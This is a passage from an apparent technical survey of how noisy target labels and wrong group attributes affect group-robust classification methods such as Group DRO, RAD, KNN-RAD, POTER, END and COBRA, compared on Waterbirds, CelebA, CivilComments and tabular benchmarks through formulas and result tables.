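All three methods refit the last layer of a network with clean features, using labels with the same amount of noise. RAD and SELF therefore collapsed mainly because of how they choose examples. Group upweighting had the advantage of using the true background of every image. On CelebA, RAD still reached 81.8% at 10% noise but fell to zero at 20%, while SELF fell to about 60% at 10% noise and stayed there.

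A score of 0.7% is far worse than guessing, because a model that learns mostly from reversed labels learns to give the wrong answer. Lee and colleagues (2022) found the same with JTT in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*. With 20% noise on Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, so reversing every prediction would have given 86.5%. Even a small sample of clean labels would reveal a failure like this.

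Smaller amounts of noise can reverse a ranking without such an obvious failure. On Waterbirds without noise, JTT scored 84.6% and ERM 68.7%. With 10% noise, JTT fell behind, scoring 56.5% to ERM's 64.8%, although JTT's score varied by about 8 points between runs.

### How Group DRO can choose the wrong group

Group DRO weights whole groups rather than single examples, but these weights also grow with the loss. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) show how this can go wrong, using a small dataset with two majority groups of 450 examples each and a minority of 100. Each example consists of two random numbers, and the label records whether their sum is positive. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one majority group and trained a linear classifier, which is too simple to memorise individual errors. The noisy group had the highest loss throughout, so Group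 DRO trained only on that group and ignored the clean minority.

More training could not have solved this. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the lowest average loss a classifier can expect without memorising errors is

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50,

while the loss on the clean groups can fall almost to zero. Group DRO keeps putting its weight on a loss that no classifier can remove.

Piratla and colleagues compared Group DRO with their own method, Common Gradient Descent (CGD), which favours the group whose training step most reduces the average loss across all groups. The worst group's test loss was 0.35 for Group DRO and 0.25 for CGD. Group DRO's higher loss may partly reflect lower confidence rather than more mistakes, because a model that fits 20% noise well is only about 80% sure of its answers. In a similar test with handwritten digits and a deep network, worst-group accuracy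 was 85.9% for Group DRO and 88.8% for CGD. Neither test included ordinary training (ERM), so they don't show whether it would have done better than Group DRO.

A deep network can lower the noisy group's loss by memorising its wrong labels, but the strong regularisation that Group DRO needs probably prevents this.

### Why noise could make ordinary training rely on shortcuts

Qiao and Low (2024) argue in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that label noise can make ERM rely more on spurious attributes, even though ERM gives every example the same weight. They compare two classifiers that fit every recorded label in the training set. One uses features that determine the true label, such as the shape of the bird, and the other uses the spurious attribute. Each memorises the examples whose recorded labels its features don't predict.

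Let n be the number of training examples, γ the share in which the spurious attribute matches the true label, and η the share of flipped labels. The classifier that uses real features has to memorise ηn examples. The one that uses the spurious attribute has to memorise n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]. The difference is

extra examples to memorise = n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

Label noise reduces the number of extra images a model must memorise if it relies on the background instead of the bird. In Waterbirds, where n(1 − γ) is 240, the number of minority images, the model must memorise 240 extra images if the labels are clean, 192 at 10% noise and 96 at 30%.

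This matters because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut classifier very probably has smaller weights overall if

‖w_real‖² − ‖w_spurious‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

The left side is how much more weight the real features need than the spurious ones, and C is the average weight needed to memorise one example. More noise shrinks the right side, so the condition becomes easier to meet.

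The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires a linear classifier with far more input features than training examples, real features that can separate the clean data perfectly, and a spurious attribute that is at least as easy to learn as the real features. A simulation met these conditions with 1,000 examples and a 99% match between attribute and label. Without noise, ERM was almost perfect on the minority. Its minority error rose steadily as noise increased and fell with more training data.

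Evidence from photographs that label noise makes networks rely more on spurious attributes is weaker. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 48.7% without noise and 48.5% with 30% noise. The drop should have been larger if noise had made the network rely more on gender. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 62.9%, but the result with noise varied by 6 points between runs.

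### Invariance methods on synthetic and real data

Qiao and Low also tested two methods that resist memorising, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and V-REx. Both need training data from several "environments", such as cameras in different places, and train the model to rely on features that work equally well in all of them. Once the model's confidence in an example passes a threshold, the IRM penalty pushes it back down, which makes individual wrong labels hard to memorise.

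This helped on the coloured digits of CMNIST. Colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test data. As noise increased, IRM and V-REx lost much less accuracy than ERM, and Group DRO did slightly worse than those two. In a longer run with 25% noise, Group DRO also memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not.

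The advantage disappeared when they used photographs and treated each of the four groups as an environment:

| Method | Waterbirds, no noise | Waterbirds, 10% | CelebA, no noise | CelebA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7% | 61.4% | 88.1% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | 84.9% | 61.9% | 87.6% | 63.0% |
| IRM | 87.0% | 58.8% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| V-REx | 87.4% | 59.2% | 89.3% | 60.2% |

V-REx ranked first of these four methods on both datasets without noise, but third with noise. Most of the gaps were only a few points, and results varied by up to 2 points between runs. When Qiao and Low instead mixed the groups into two environments, V-REx did best at 10% noise on both datasets, but IRM still trailed ERM.

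They suggest three reasons for the difference between digits and photographs. Networks that start from pretrained features need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorise errors. Gender may also be harder to learn than hair colour, whereas the colour of a digit is easier to learn than its shape. Finally, the mixed environments differed by less than 2 points in how often the spurious attribute matched the label, which may be too little for an invariance method to use. The difference for the digits was 10 points.

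The ERM in this table gives each group equal weight, which explains its high scores without noise. With noisy labels, it lost about 25 points on both datasets, as much as Group DRO, so Group DRO's focus on the group with the highest loss can't fully explain the drop. When a training method puts a quarter of its weight on 56 waterbirds on land, a few wrong labels among them may be enough to hurt performance.

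### Noise spread evenly over the training data

Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels and compared their own method, POTER, with Group DRO, AFR, and Stromberg and colleagues' KNN-RAD.

KNN-RAD tries to repair the labels before running RAD. It replaces each image's label with the majority label among the k images whose features, as learned by a network, are most similar. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a vote among 15 neighbours of the same true class is wrong only about 5% of the time.

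POTER weights training images by comparing them with a reference set of correctly labelled validation images, rather than by their loss. The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Within each recorded class, every training image gets a score fᵢ, which measures how much giving that image more weight would worsen the match. Its weight is then proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A landbird labelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it looks unlike the reference waterbirds. A typical waterbird on water also gets little, because the training data contain too many such images. An ordinary network then trains once on the weighted data.

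The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, with the spread between runs.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 1.6 | 54.3 ± 1.0 | 52.2 ± 3.6 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 ± 0.9 | 58.7 ± 0.4 | 61.2 ± 5.9 | 52.9 ± 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0 ± 0.1 | 82.4 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 2.1 |
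| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 ± 0.3 | 89.4 ± 0.4 | 87.9 ± 1.6 | 85.3 ± 1.4 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 59.5 ± 2.6 | 54.8 ± 1.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 ± 2.3 | 69.4 ± 4.8 | 67.7 ± 2.4 | 58.8 ± 6.3 |
| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9 ± 0.0 | 80.0 ± 0.9 | 78.1 ± 1.3 | 70.2 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 1.0 | 78.2 ± 0.4 |

On CelebA without noise, Group DRO leads KNN-RAD by 5.4 points and AFR by 8.4. With 10% noise, it clearly falls behind KNN-RAD, trailing by 13.1 points. It also trails AFR by 2.5 points, but that gap is well within AFR's spread, and AFR is clearly ahead only at 20% noise.

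Group DRO also lost points in Qiao and Low's experiments. On CelebA at 10% noise, it lost 22 points in this paper and 25 in theirs. On Waterbirds, it lost 18 points in this paper and 23 in theirs.

One possible cause is that wrong target labels also corrupt the groups. If a developer formed the Waterbirds groups from labels with 10% flipped, the group recorded as waterbirds on land would contain about 350 landbirds and only about 50 real waterbirds. In CelebA, the group recorded as blond men would contain about 6,700 non-blond men and 1,250 blond men. Group DRO would then give the most weight to a group in which more than 80% of the labels are wrong.

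Jo and colleagues leave ERM out of their noise tests. Oh and colleagues include it, and it reached 64.9% on Waterbirds at 20% noise and 62.9% at 30%, better than Group DRO and AFR in the table above. The two papers used different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a robust method can do worse than ordinary ERM.

The ranking was different on CivilComments. AFR had the lowest score of the four methods without noise (66.2%) and the highest at 20% noise (65.4%), while Group DRO fell from 69.0% to 50.1% at 30% noise. Jo and colleagues point out that toxic comments are rare for every identity, so balancing the two classes already gives much of the benefit. AFR balances them, and with noisy labels the settings chosen on the validation data gave high-loss comments little extra weight. The differences between AFR, KNN-RAD and POTER at 20% and 30% noise are small.

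### Noise only in the smallest groups

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups, which are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. The table shows the worst-group accuracies.

| Minority labels flipped | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
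| 20% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 84.8% | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 82.4% | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

Flipping 60% of the minority labels in Waterbirds changes about 144 labels, or 3% of the training set. Flipping 30% of all labels changes about 1,440. Yet KNN-RAD scored 7.5% with the 144 errors and 68.9% with the 1,440, so the overall error rate is a poor predictor of the harm done.

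The neighbour vote explains much of this. It works as long as most of an image's neighbours have correct labels. When 60% of a group's labels are wrong, a vote among 15 neighbours from that group gives the wrong answer about 79% of the time, so voting adds errors. Stromberg and colleagues had warned that the method might not clean up a small, especially noisy cluster.

But KNN-RAD loses accuracy well before half the labels are wrong, and group size may be one reason. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so when more than 112 neighbours vote, most votes always come from other groups. If the features reflect the background as well as the bird, many of those neighbours will be landbirds on land. The vote can then overrule even a correct "waterbird" label. A larger k makes this more likely, and Stromberg and colleagues found that higher noise requires a larger k.

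CelebA may be less affected because a blond man's neighbours include many blond women, whose labels are all unflipped in this experiment.

Minority noise also affects the loss differently from random noise. A waterbird on land mislabelled "landbird" fits the background shortcut, so a network that uses the shortcut has a low loss on it. A method that searches for high-loss examples will overlook this image, and ordinary training will reinforce the link between land backgrounds and the label "landbird".

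At 50% noise, the minority labels carry no information about the birds, and at 60% they are wrong more often than right. POTER still scores 78% to 85% at 60% noise, so it must be learning from other data, including the majority groups and the reference set. In this Waterbirds experiment, the reference set consists of 599 minority images with unflipped labels, more than twice the 240 minority images in the training set.

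### Choosing examples by uncertainty or influence

Oh and colleagues proposed END, a method that gives more weight to examples on which a network is uncertain. An image of a duck in a forest contains conflicting evidence, so the network's prediction should be uncertain whatever the image's label. For a simple linear model, they prove that high-loss examples are more likely than average to be mislabelled, but the most uncertain examples are not.

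This works only if the network hasn't memorised the wrong labels. END therefore trains its first network with a loss that is less sensitive to errors. It also penalises overconfidence and averages predictions from several stages of training. It then trains a second network on data with extra copies of the uncertain examples. With 30% noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the images selected as uncertain came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

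END gives up some accuracy on clean data for stability under noise. Oh and colleagues compared it with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which guesses missing group attributes and then applies Group DRO. On CelebA, SSA led 89.9% to 82.6% without noise, but END led 79.7% to 73.5% at 10% noise. On Waterbirds, END overtook SSA between 10% and 20% noise.

END has also been tested on laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, which are naturally noisy. On one dataset, the worst group's average squared error was 0.860 for ERM, 1.196 for a method that repeats high-loss examples, and 0.785 for END. The difference between END and ERM is smaller than ERM's spread between runs (0.14). The test values presumably contain measurement errors too, so these scores mix the effects of noise in training and test data.

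GSR, the method in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, learns its features from about 90% of the training data and refits the last layer on the rest, giving each example in this refitting data a weight. It chooses the weights by estimating how a small change in each one would affect the loss of the worst groups in a separate, group-labelled target set. When the researchers flipped up to 40% of the labels in the refitting data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds barely fell, and almost all the mislabelled minority images received weights close to zero.

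This test is much easier than it sounds. Flipping 40% of the labels in a tenth of the training data corrupts only 4% of all training labels, and the features and the target set's labels stay correct.

### What the rankings depend on

Which labels researchers corrupt can matter more than which method they use. On Waterbirds with 20% noise, KNN-RAD scored 89.9% in its developers' paper and 74.7% in tests by Jo and colleagues. The developers started from a network trained on clean labels, whereas Jo and colleagues let the noise affect all of the training. POTER scored 87.9% at the same noise level, 13 points above KNN-RAD's lower result and 2 points below its higher one.

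The papers that propose END, KNN-RAD and POTER each rank their own method first on Waterbirds at 20% noise. Qiao and Low, who proposed no new method, found that no method was consistently best on real data. Developers usually know how to get the best results from their own method, so independent tests would be more convincing.

POTER has another advantage over group DRO, which uses the clean validation labels only to choose settings, because POTER also uses them to weight the training data. Jo and colleagues' noise tests don't include the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, which learns directly from the validation labels, so it is unclear how much POTER's weighting adds to what the clean labels alone could provide. They also built the reference set differently for random noise and for minority noise, so a developer who didn't know which kind the data contained would have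 to try both versions.

They did test errors in the reference set, by flipping 30% of its labels. About 60% of the reference images labelled "waterbird" then showed landbirds, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 82.5%. They added no noise to the training labels in this test, but in a real dataset the same annotators would probably have made errors in both sets.

The "no noise" columns also contain errors. The mislabelled species in Waterbirds make up about 1.5% of its images, while the lowest rate of random noise in any of these experiments is 10%. If CelebA scores fell linearly between 0% and 10% noise, KNN-RAD would take the lead from Group DRO at about 3%, and AFR would overtake Group DRO at about 8%. Real errors also follow patterns that random flips lack, so even an experiment at 1.5% random noise might not show how much the existing errors affect the ranking.

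## What happens when the group attributes used for training or model selection are wrong?

Wrong group attributes usually harm training less than wrong target labels do. A method that balances the groups still learns from correct target labels, but it gives extra weight to the wrong examples, so its worst-group accuracy falls towards that of a method without balancing. How far it falls depends largely on how unequal the groups are.

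### How a small group fills up with members of a large one

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. If the recorded background is wrong for a random 10% of the images, the group recorded as waterbirds on land loses about 6 of its 56 images and gains about 106 images of waterbirds on water. Only about a third of the resulting 156 or so images actually show waterbirds on land.

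Balancing gives each recorded group a quarter of the total weight. If the attributes are correct, waterbirds on land get a quarter, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training. The table shows how their share shrinks as attribute errors increase.

| Backgrounds flipped | Images recorded as waterbirds on land | Of these, really on land | Weight on real waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 100% | 25.0% |
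| 1% | 66 | 84% | 21.0% |
| 5% | 106 | 50% | 12.6% |
| 10% | 156 | 32% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 256 | 17% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 557 | 5% | 2.5% |

At 50%, the recorded background is no better than a coin toss, so balancing the four groups only balances the two types of bird.

All the images that enter the group by mistake still have the correct target label, "waterbird", so flipped backgrounds mostly cancel the benefit of balancing. Flipped target labels can do more harm because they can teach a model to give wrong answers, which is how some methods in the previous section fell below 1% accuracy.

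Errors in the group attributes can also make the smallest group look larger than it is. Downsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so if 10% of the attributes were wrong, it would keep 156 images per group instead of 56. The balanced set would grow from 224 images to 624, but only about 51 of them would actually show waterbirds on land.

Group DRO has a further problem because it weights each group by its loss. Waterbirds on water are easy for a model that relies on the background, so when they are mislabelled as waterbirds on land, they lower that group's average loss. If about a third of the recorded group are real waterbirds on land, with a loss of 2.0, and the rest have a loss of 0.1, the group's average is only about 0.7, and Group DRO will give it too little weight.

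### Why downsampling and upweighting fall to the level of ERM

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, worked out this effect for last-layer retraining. They first proved that downsampling and upweighting lead to the same model with unlimited data. Upweighting multiplies each group's loss by the inverse of the group's share of the data, so every group has equal influence, as it does under downsampling.

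The accuracy prediction uses a model in which the features reaching the last layer form four clouds of points, one for each group. The clouds have the same symmetric shape, and their centres form a parallelogram, so changing the background shifts the features by the same amount for both classes. The classes are equally common, with each of the two minority groups making up a share π of the data and each majority group 1/2 − π.

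If a share p of the attributes are flipped, each minority group appears to have the share

r = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π),

and after balancing, its true members have the share

s = (1 − p)π / (4r) + pπ / (4(1/2 − r)).

This share falls from 1/4 when there are no errors to π when half of the attributes are wrong. For a linear classifier trained with squared loss, the worst-group accuracy is

Φ( (D² − cC²) / (2√(D² + c²C²)) ), where c = (1 − 4s) / (1 + 2s(1 − 2s)C²).

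D is the distance between the classes and C is the distance between the backgrounds, both measured relative to the spread of the clouds. Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution if the clouds are Gaussian. The number c measures how much the classifier relies on the background and is zero if the groups are truly balanced.

Stromberg and colleagues illustrate the model with a dataset in which each minority group makes up 2% of the examples, D² is about 20.8 and C² is 250. For those values, the formulas give these results.

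| Attributes flipped | True share of each minority group after balancing | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 84.8% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 46.4% |

ERM ignores the attributes, so it scores 46.4% at every noise level. Balancing with noisy attributes is never worse than ERM in this model, and it has no effect if the groups are already equally large.

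Real data may not meet these assumptions. For example, when data is limited, downsampling gives more variable results than upweighting because it discards examples.

### How RAD avoids recorded attributes

Stromberg and colleagues' method from the previous section, RAD (Regularized Annotation of Domains), gives extra weight to the errors of a simple linear classifier. A strong penalty on the sum of the classifier's absolute weights pushes most of them to zero, so it keeps only a few highly predictive features, which are often the spurious ones. An example that the classifier gets wrong probably contradicts the shortcut, so RAD treats it as a minority example.

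The effect of the penalty type depends on the dataset. Replacing the original penalty with one on squared weights, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 83.5% to 68.4% but changed it by only 0.3 points on Waterbirds.

SELF relies on the mistakes of the network's original last layer. Stromberg and colleagues argue that a newly trained classifier's mistakes can be more informative, because the classifier can be made to depend more heavily on the shortcut.

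### When RAD overtakes balancing

Stromberg and colleagues used nearly the same set-up as the label-noise experiments in the previous section, but flipped group attributes instead of target labels in the half of the validation data used for refitting. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In MultiNLI, the attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "no" or "never". Negations are more common when the two sentences contradict each other. The coloured digits here have correct target labels.

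| Dataset | Method | No noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Downsampling | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| CelebA | Upweighting | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | Downsampling | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| MultiNLI | Upweighting | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
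| MultiNLI | RAD | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Coloured digits | Downsampling | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Coloured digits | Upweighting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Coloured digits | RAD | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

At 5% noise, RAD beats upweighting but not downsampling on CelebA, and downsampling but not upweighting on MultiNLI. It beats both methods on those datasets at 10% noise, and on the coloured digits at 15%. According to the paper's abstract, RAD wins on several datasets with only 5% noise. It does beat both methods at that level on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it was already ahead on those two datasets without any noise.

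The noise level at which RAD overtakes downsampling on CelebA is uncertain, because RAD's lead at 10% noise is only half a point, less than the spread between runs. In a separate test, downsampling with the average of ten fits, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, scored 87.3% without noise, 83.8% at 5% and 79.2% at 10%. Averaging makes the result depend less on which sample is drawn, but it can't correct wrong attributes.

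The theory predicts that, with enough noise, balancing will do no better than plain refitting, which scored 65.4% on MultiNLI. Both balancing methods were within a point of that at 10% noise. On CelebA, the methods should stay above plain refitting's 44.3%, because the theory assumes equally common classes and blond people are a minority there. Even with random attributes, group balancing would balance blond against non-blond people, and downsampling by class alone scored 74.5%. Using group attributes as well had raised that by 11.6 points, and 20% noise removed about 7 of them.

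Noise had almost no effect on results for the other two datasets, but this is little evidence of robustness. The Waterbirds validation set already has equal numbers of each bird type on land and water, so random flips leave the backgrounds balanced. In CivilComments, balancing toxic and harmless comments without group attributes scored 81.6%, as high as any method that used them.

RAD needs correct attributes too. The researchers chose its three settings (two penalties and the extra weight) by worst-group accuracy on the clean half of the validation data. For CelebA, that half contains about 91 blond men. The researchers describe choosing settings without clean attributes as an open question.

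Although RAD helps when group attributes are wrong, it is sensitive to wrong target labels. When the same researchers flipped 20% of the CelebA target labels in the experiments described in the previous section, RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to zero. A developer who doubts the gender records therefore has a reason to use RAD only if they trust the hair colour labels.

### Fourteen classifiers with the wrong sex

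Ghosh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about methods that trust recorded attributes. They compared 14 classifiers on four datasets: two California census tasks (public health insurance and employment), law school admissions, and hospital readmission of diabetes patients. They repeated each test ten times, flipping the recorded sex but scoring fairness with the original records.

| How the classifiers use sex | Consistently good | Main problems in the others |
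|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input, with no fairness goal | none | fairness changed with noise on three datasets |
| As a correct record, to improve fairness | SREW, EGR | LFR had low accuracy, ROC was unfair on every dataset, and CALEQ's fairness changed with noise |
| As a record that may be wrong | PRIV | MDRO and SOFT had low accuracy |
| Not at all | ARL | DRO had low accuracy on two datasets |

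SREW reweights each combination of sex and target label, much as group upweighting does. EGR turns a fairness constraint into a series of weighted classification tasks. PRIV allows for random changes made to attributes to protect privacy. ARL trains a second network to find regions of the data where the classifier makes many errors and gives those regions more weight.

No classifier was best on every dataset, and the methods designed for noisy attributes did not consistently beat the others. Many of the failures also occurred without noise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that some standard fairness methods cope well with noise and that more complex ones may be unnecessary. Stromberg and colleagues, by contrast, say of noisy attributes that "it is necessary to ignore them altogether".

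Group size probably explains much of the disagreement. Men and women are about equally common in census data, so if 10% of the records list the wrong sex, about 90% of the people recorded as women are still women. Waterbirds on land are a much smaller group, and at the same error rate only a third of the examples recorded as waterbirds on land belong there.

The good results for SREW and EGR may also be weak evidence about those methods. When sex is recorded wrongly for half of the people, the record carries no information about their true sex, so SREW can give the sexes different weights only by chance. If SREW still appears fair, the model probably needed little correction. The two classifiers without a fairness goal were already roughly fair on the law school and diabetes data before any noise was added.

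The fairness score is a further limitation:

½ [ (false positive rate for women − for men) + (true positive rate for women − for men) ].

Zero counts as perfectly fair, but the two differences can cancel. If a model's false positive rate is 10 points higher for women and its true positive rate is 10 points lower, it scores zero even though it is less accurate for women in both classes, which worst-group accuracy would reveal.

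The two papers agree that developers need some reliable demographic data. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this is true even for a method that ignores sex, because developers otherwise can't check whether the method works.

### Missing attributes and guessed ones

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* shows that deleting distrusted attributes and training only on the examples that still have them can work badly. Its experiments kept the attributes of about 10% of the training examples, which left 508 Waterbirds images, only 5 of them in the smallest group. The table shows accuracy on the minority group.

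| Method | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | UCI Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all examples | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Group DRO, only examples with attributes | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO, all examples | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO, all attributes known | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Group DRO did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets because it discarded 90% of the examples. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* introduces Worst-off DRO, which keeps them. It considers assigning the unlabelled examples to groups in every way that roughly matches the known group proportions, and trains against the assignment with the highest loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is at least as high as the loss Group DRO would minimise with complete attributes.

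The method beat ERM on all four datasets but recovered only a small part of the possible gain on CelebA. It tends to assign high-loss examples to small groups, so wrong target labels would probably distort these assignments too. The proportions also come from the known attributes, which is safe only if the others are missing at random. Ghosal and Li allow for uncertainty differently, by letting each example belong to several groups with different probabilities.

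In *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) compared wrong group attributes with missing ones in dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples. They propose a method, COBRA, that gives every group equal influence on the synthetic examples. They replaced some group attributes with wrong ones and measured the largest accuracy gap between groups within any class, in percentage points.

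| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary distillation | COBRA, no noise | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 10 | 100.0 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR10-S (colour or greyscale photographs) | 2 | 56.3 | 20.2 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| BFFHQ (faces) | 2 | 44.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 38.5 |

On the face data, the first 10% of errors removed about a third of COBRA's advantage. The digit data was less affected, probably because errors from a large group were spread over nine other groups instead of all going to one.

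Moslemi and colleagues take the results as evidence that COBRA tolerates moderate noise, but part of its advantage must come from something other than the group attributes, perhaps the extra real images it processes at each step. On CIFAR10-S, COBRA's gap was still 19 points smaller than ordinary distillation's when half the attributes were wrong, and with two groups, attributes that are wrong half the time carry no information.

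They also tried removing 25% of the attributes and filling them in by clustering similar images. On CIFAR10-S this produced a gap of 43.5 points, larger than with 50% random errors. All the unlabelled images in a cluster get the same attribute, so the errors depend on how the images look. This suggests that experiments with random flips could understate the harm from attributes inferred by software.

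### Choosing a model with wrong attributes

Wrong group attributes in validation data, like those in test data, can reverse the ranking of two models by worst-group accuracy. A developer who selects the model with the highest validation worst-group accuracy may therefore choose the wrong one.

CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. Suppose model A is 60% accurate on the blond men and 95% on the blond women, model B is 80% accurate on the blond men and 82% on the blond women, and both exceed 90% on everyone else.

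| Genders flipped | A's validation score | B's validation score | Chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | B |
| 5% | 75.9% | 80.9% | B |
| 10% | 82.3% | 81.3% | A |

With a 10% error rate, the developer picks a model that is 20 points worse on blond men. If the test set has the same error rate, both models score about 81% on it, so the test would not reveal the mistake.

As errors approach 50%, the recorded groups within each class become indistinguishable, and the developer is in effect choosing a model by its accuracy on the worst class. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study, uses worst-class accuracy when the attributes are unknown. This is probably still better than choosing by average accuracy, which the study cites as reducing worst-group test accuracy by more than 20%.

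The studies above don't measure how much wrong validation attributes harm the choice of settings. Stromberg and colleagues used clean attributes for this step, and other work offers only indirect evidence. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) varied how many minority examples had attributes available for choosing settings, and every method improved as the number grew. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* chose settings by the worst accuracy across groups inferred by clustering, and reports that this worked well. Imperfect groups can therefore be useful, but neither paper gives an error rate at which they stop being useful.

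A small set of checked attributes may be enough for choosing a model. *Just Train Twice* cut the validation sets of Waterbirds and CelebA to a twentieth of their size and still chose models with high worst-group accuracy. The reduced CelebA set had only about nine blond men. This probably worked because the candidate models differed greatly. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that choosing by worst-group loss was unreliable in small simulated datasets, where choosing by overall loss was often safer.

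Errors in validation attributes also matter for methods that developers describe as needing no group labels. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* argues that such methods still depend on group information for their best results. The method in *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It trains its network without group attributes, then uses the validation attributes to refit the last layer, tune its penalty and pick the final model, so a wrong validation attribute could affect all three steps. Among methods with the same access to attributes, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0%.

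## What have synthetic-noise studies on tabular data found?

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs, on which Group DRO and last-layer retraining beat ordinary training when the labels are correct. On tabular data, such as survey answers and medical records, a different kind of model performs best, so the ranking that noise could change is also different.

### The ranking on recorded labels

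*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 types of model on eight tabular datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. It divided each dataset into four groups by two binary attributes, usually race and sex. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, minimise ordinary average loss, yet on the worst group they roughly matched or beat methods designed for robustness or fairness. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy that each of four methods reached. XGBoost and LightGBM are boosting methods, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

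| Dataset | Group DRO | Ordinary neural network | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| ACS Public Coverage | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| UCI Adult | 80.7% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Diabetes survey | 85.5% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Communities and Crime | 81.6% | 78.7% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.2% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
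| German Credit | 78.9% | 75.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Student grades | 70.2% | 72.1% | 73.6% | 73.9% |

LightGBM beats Group DRO on all eight datasets, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. Group DRO also does worse than ordinary training of the same kind of neural network on five of them.

These are the best scores from many attempts, 12,544 for LightGBM and 1,620 for Group DRO. But extra attempts can't explain the whole lead, because XGBoost with its default settings beat Group DRO's best score on four datasets, including the two largest.

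The groups also differ from those in CelebA, because they don't depend on the target label. On UCI Adult, a simple model is more accurate on women than on men, so the worst group is probably white men, who make up a large part of the data. A model that does well on average will then usually do well on the worst group too. Gardner and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.87 between average and worst-group scores.

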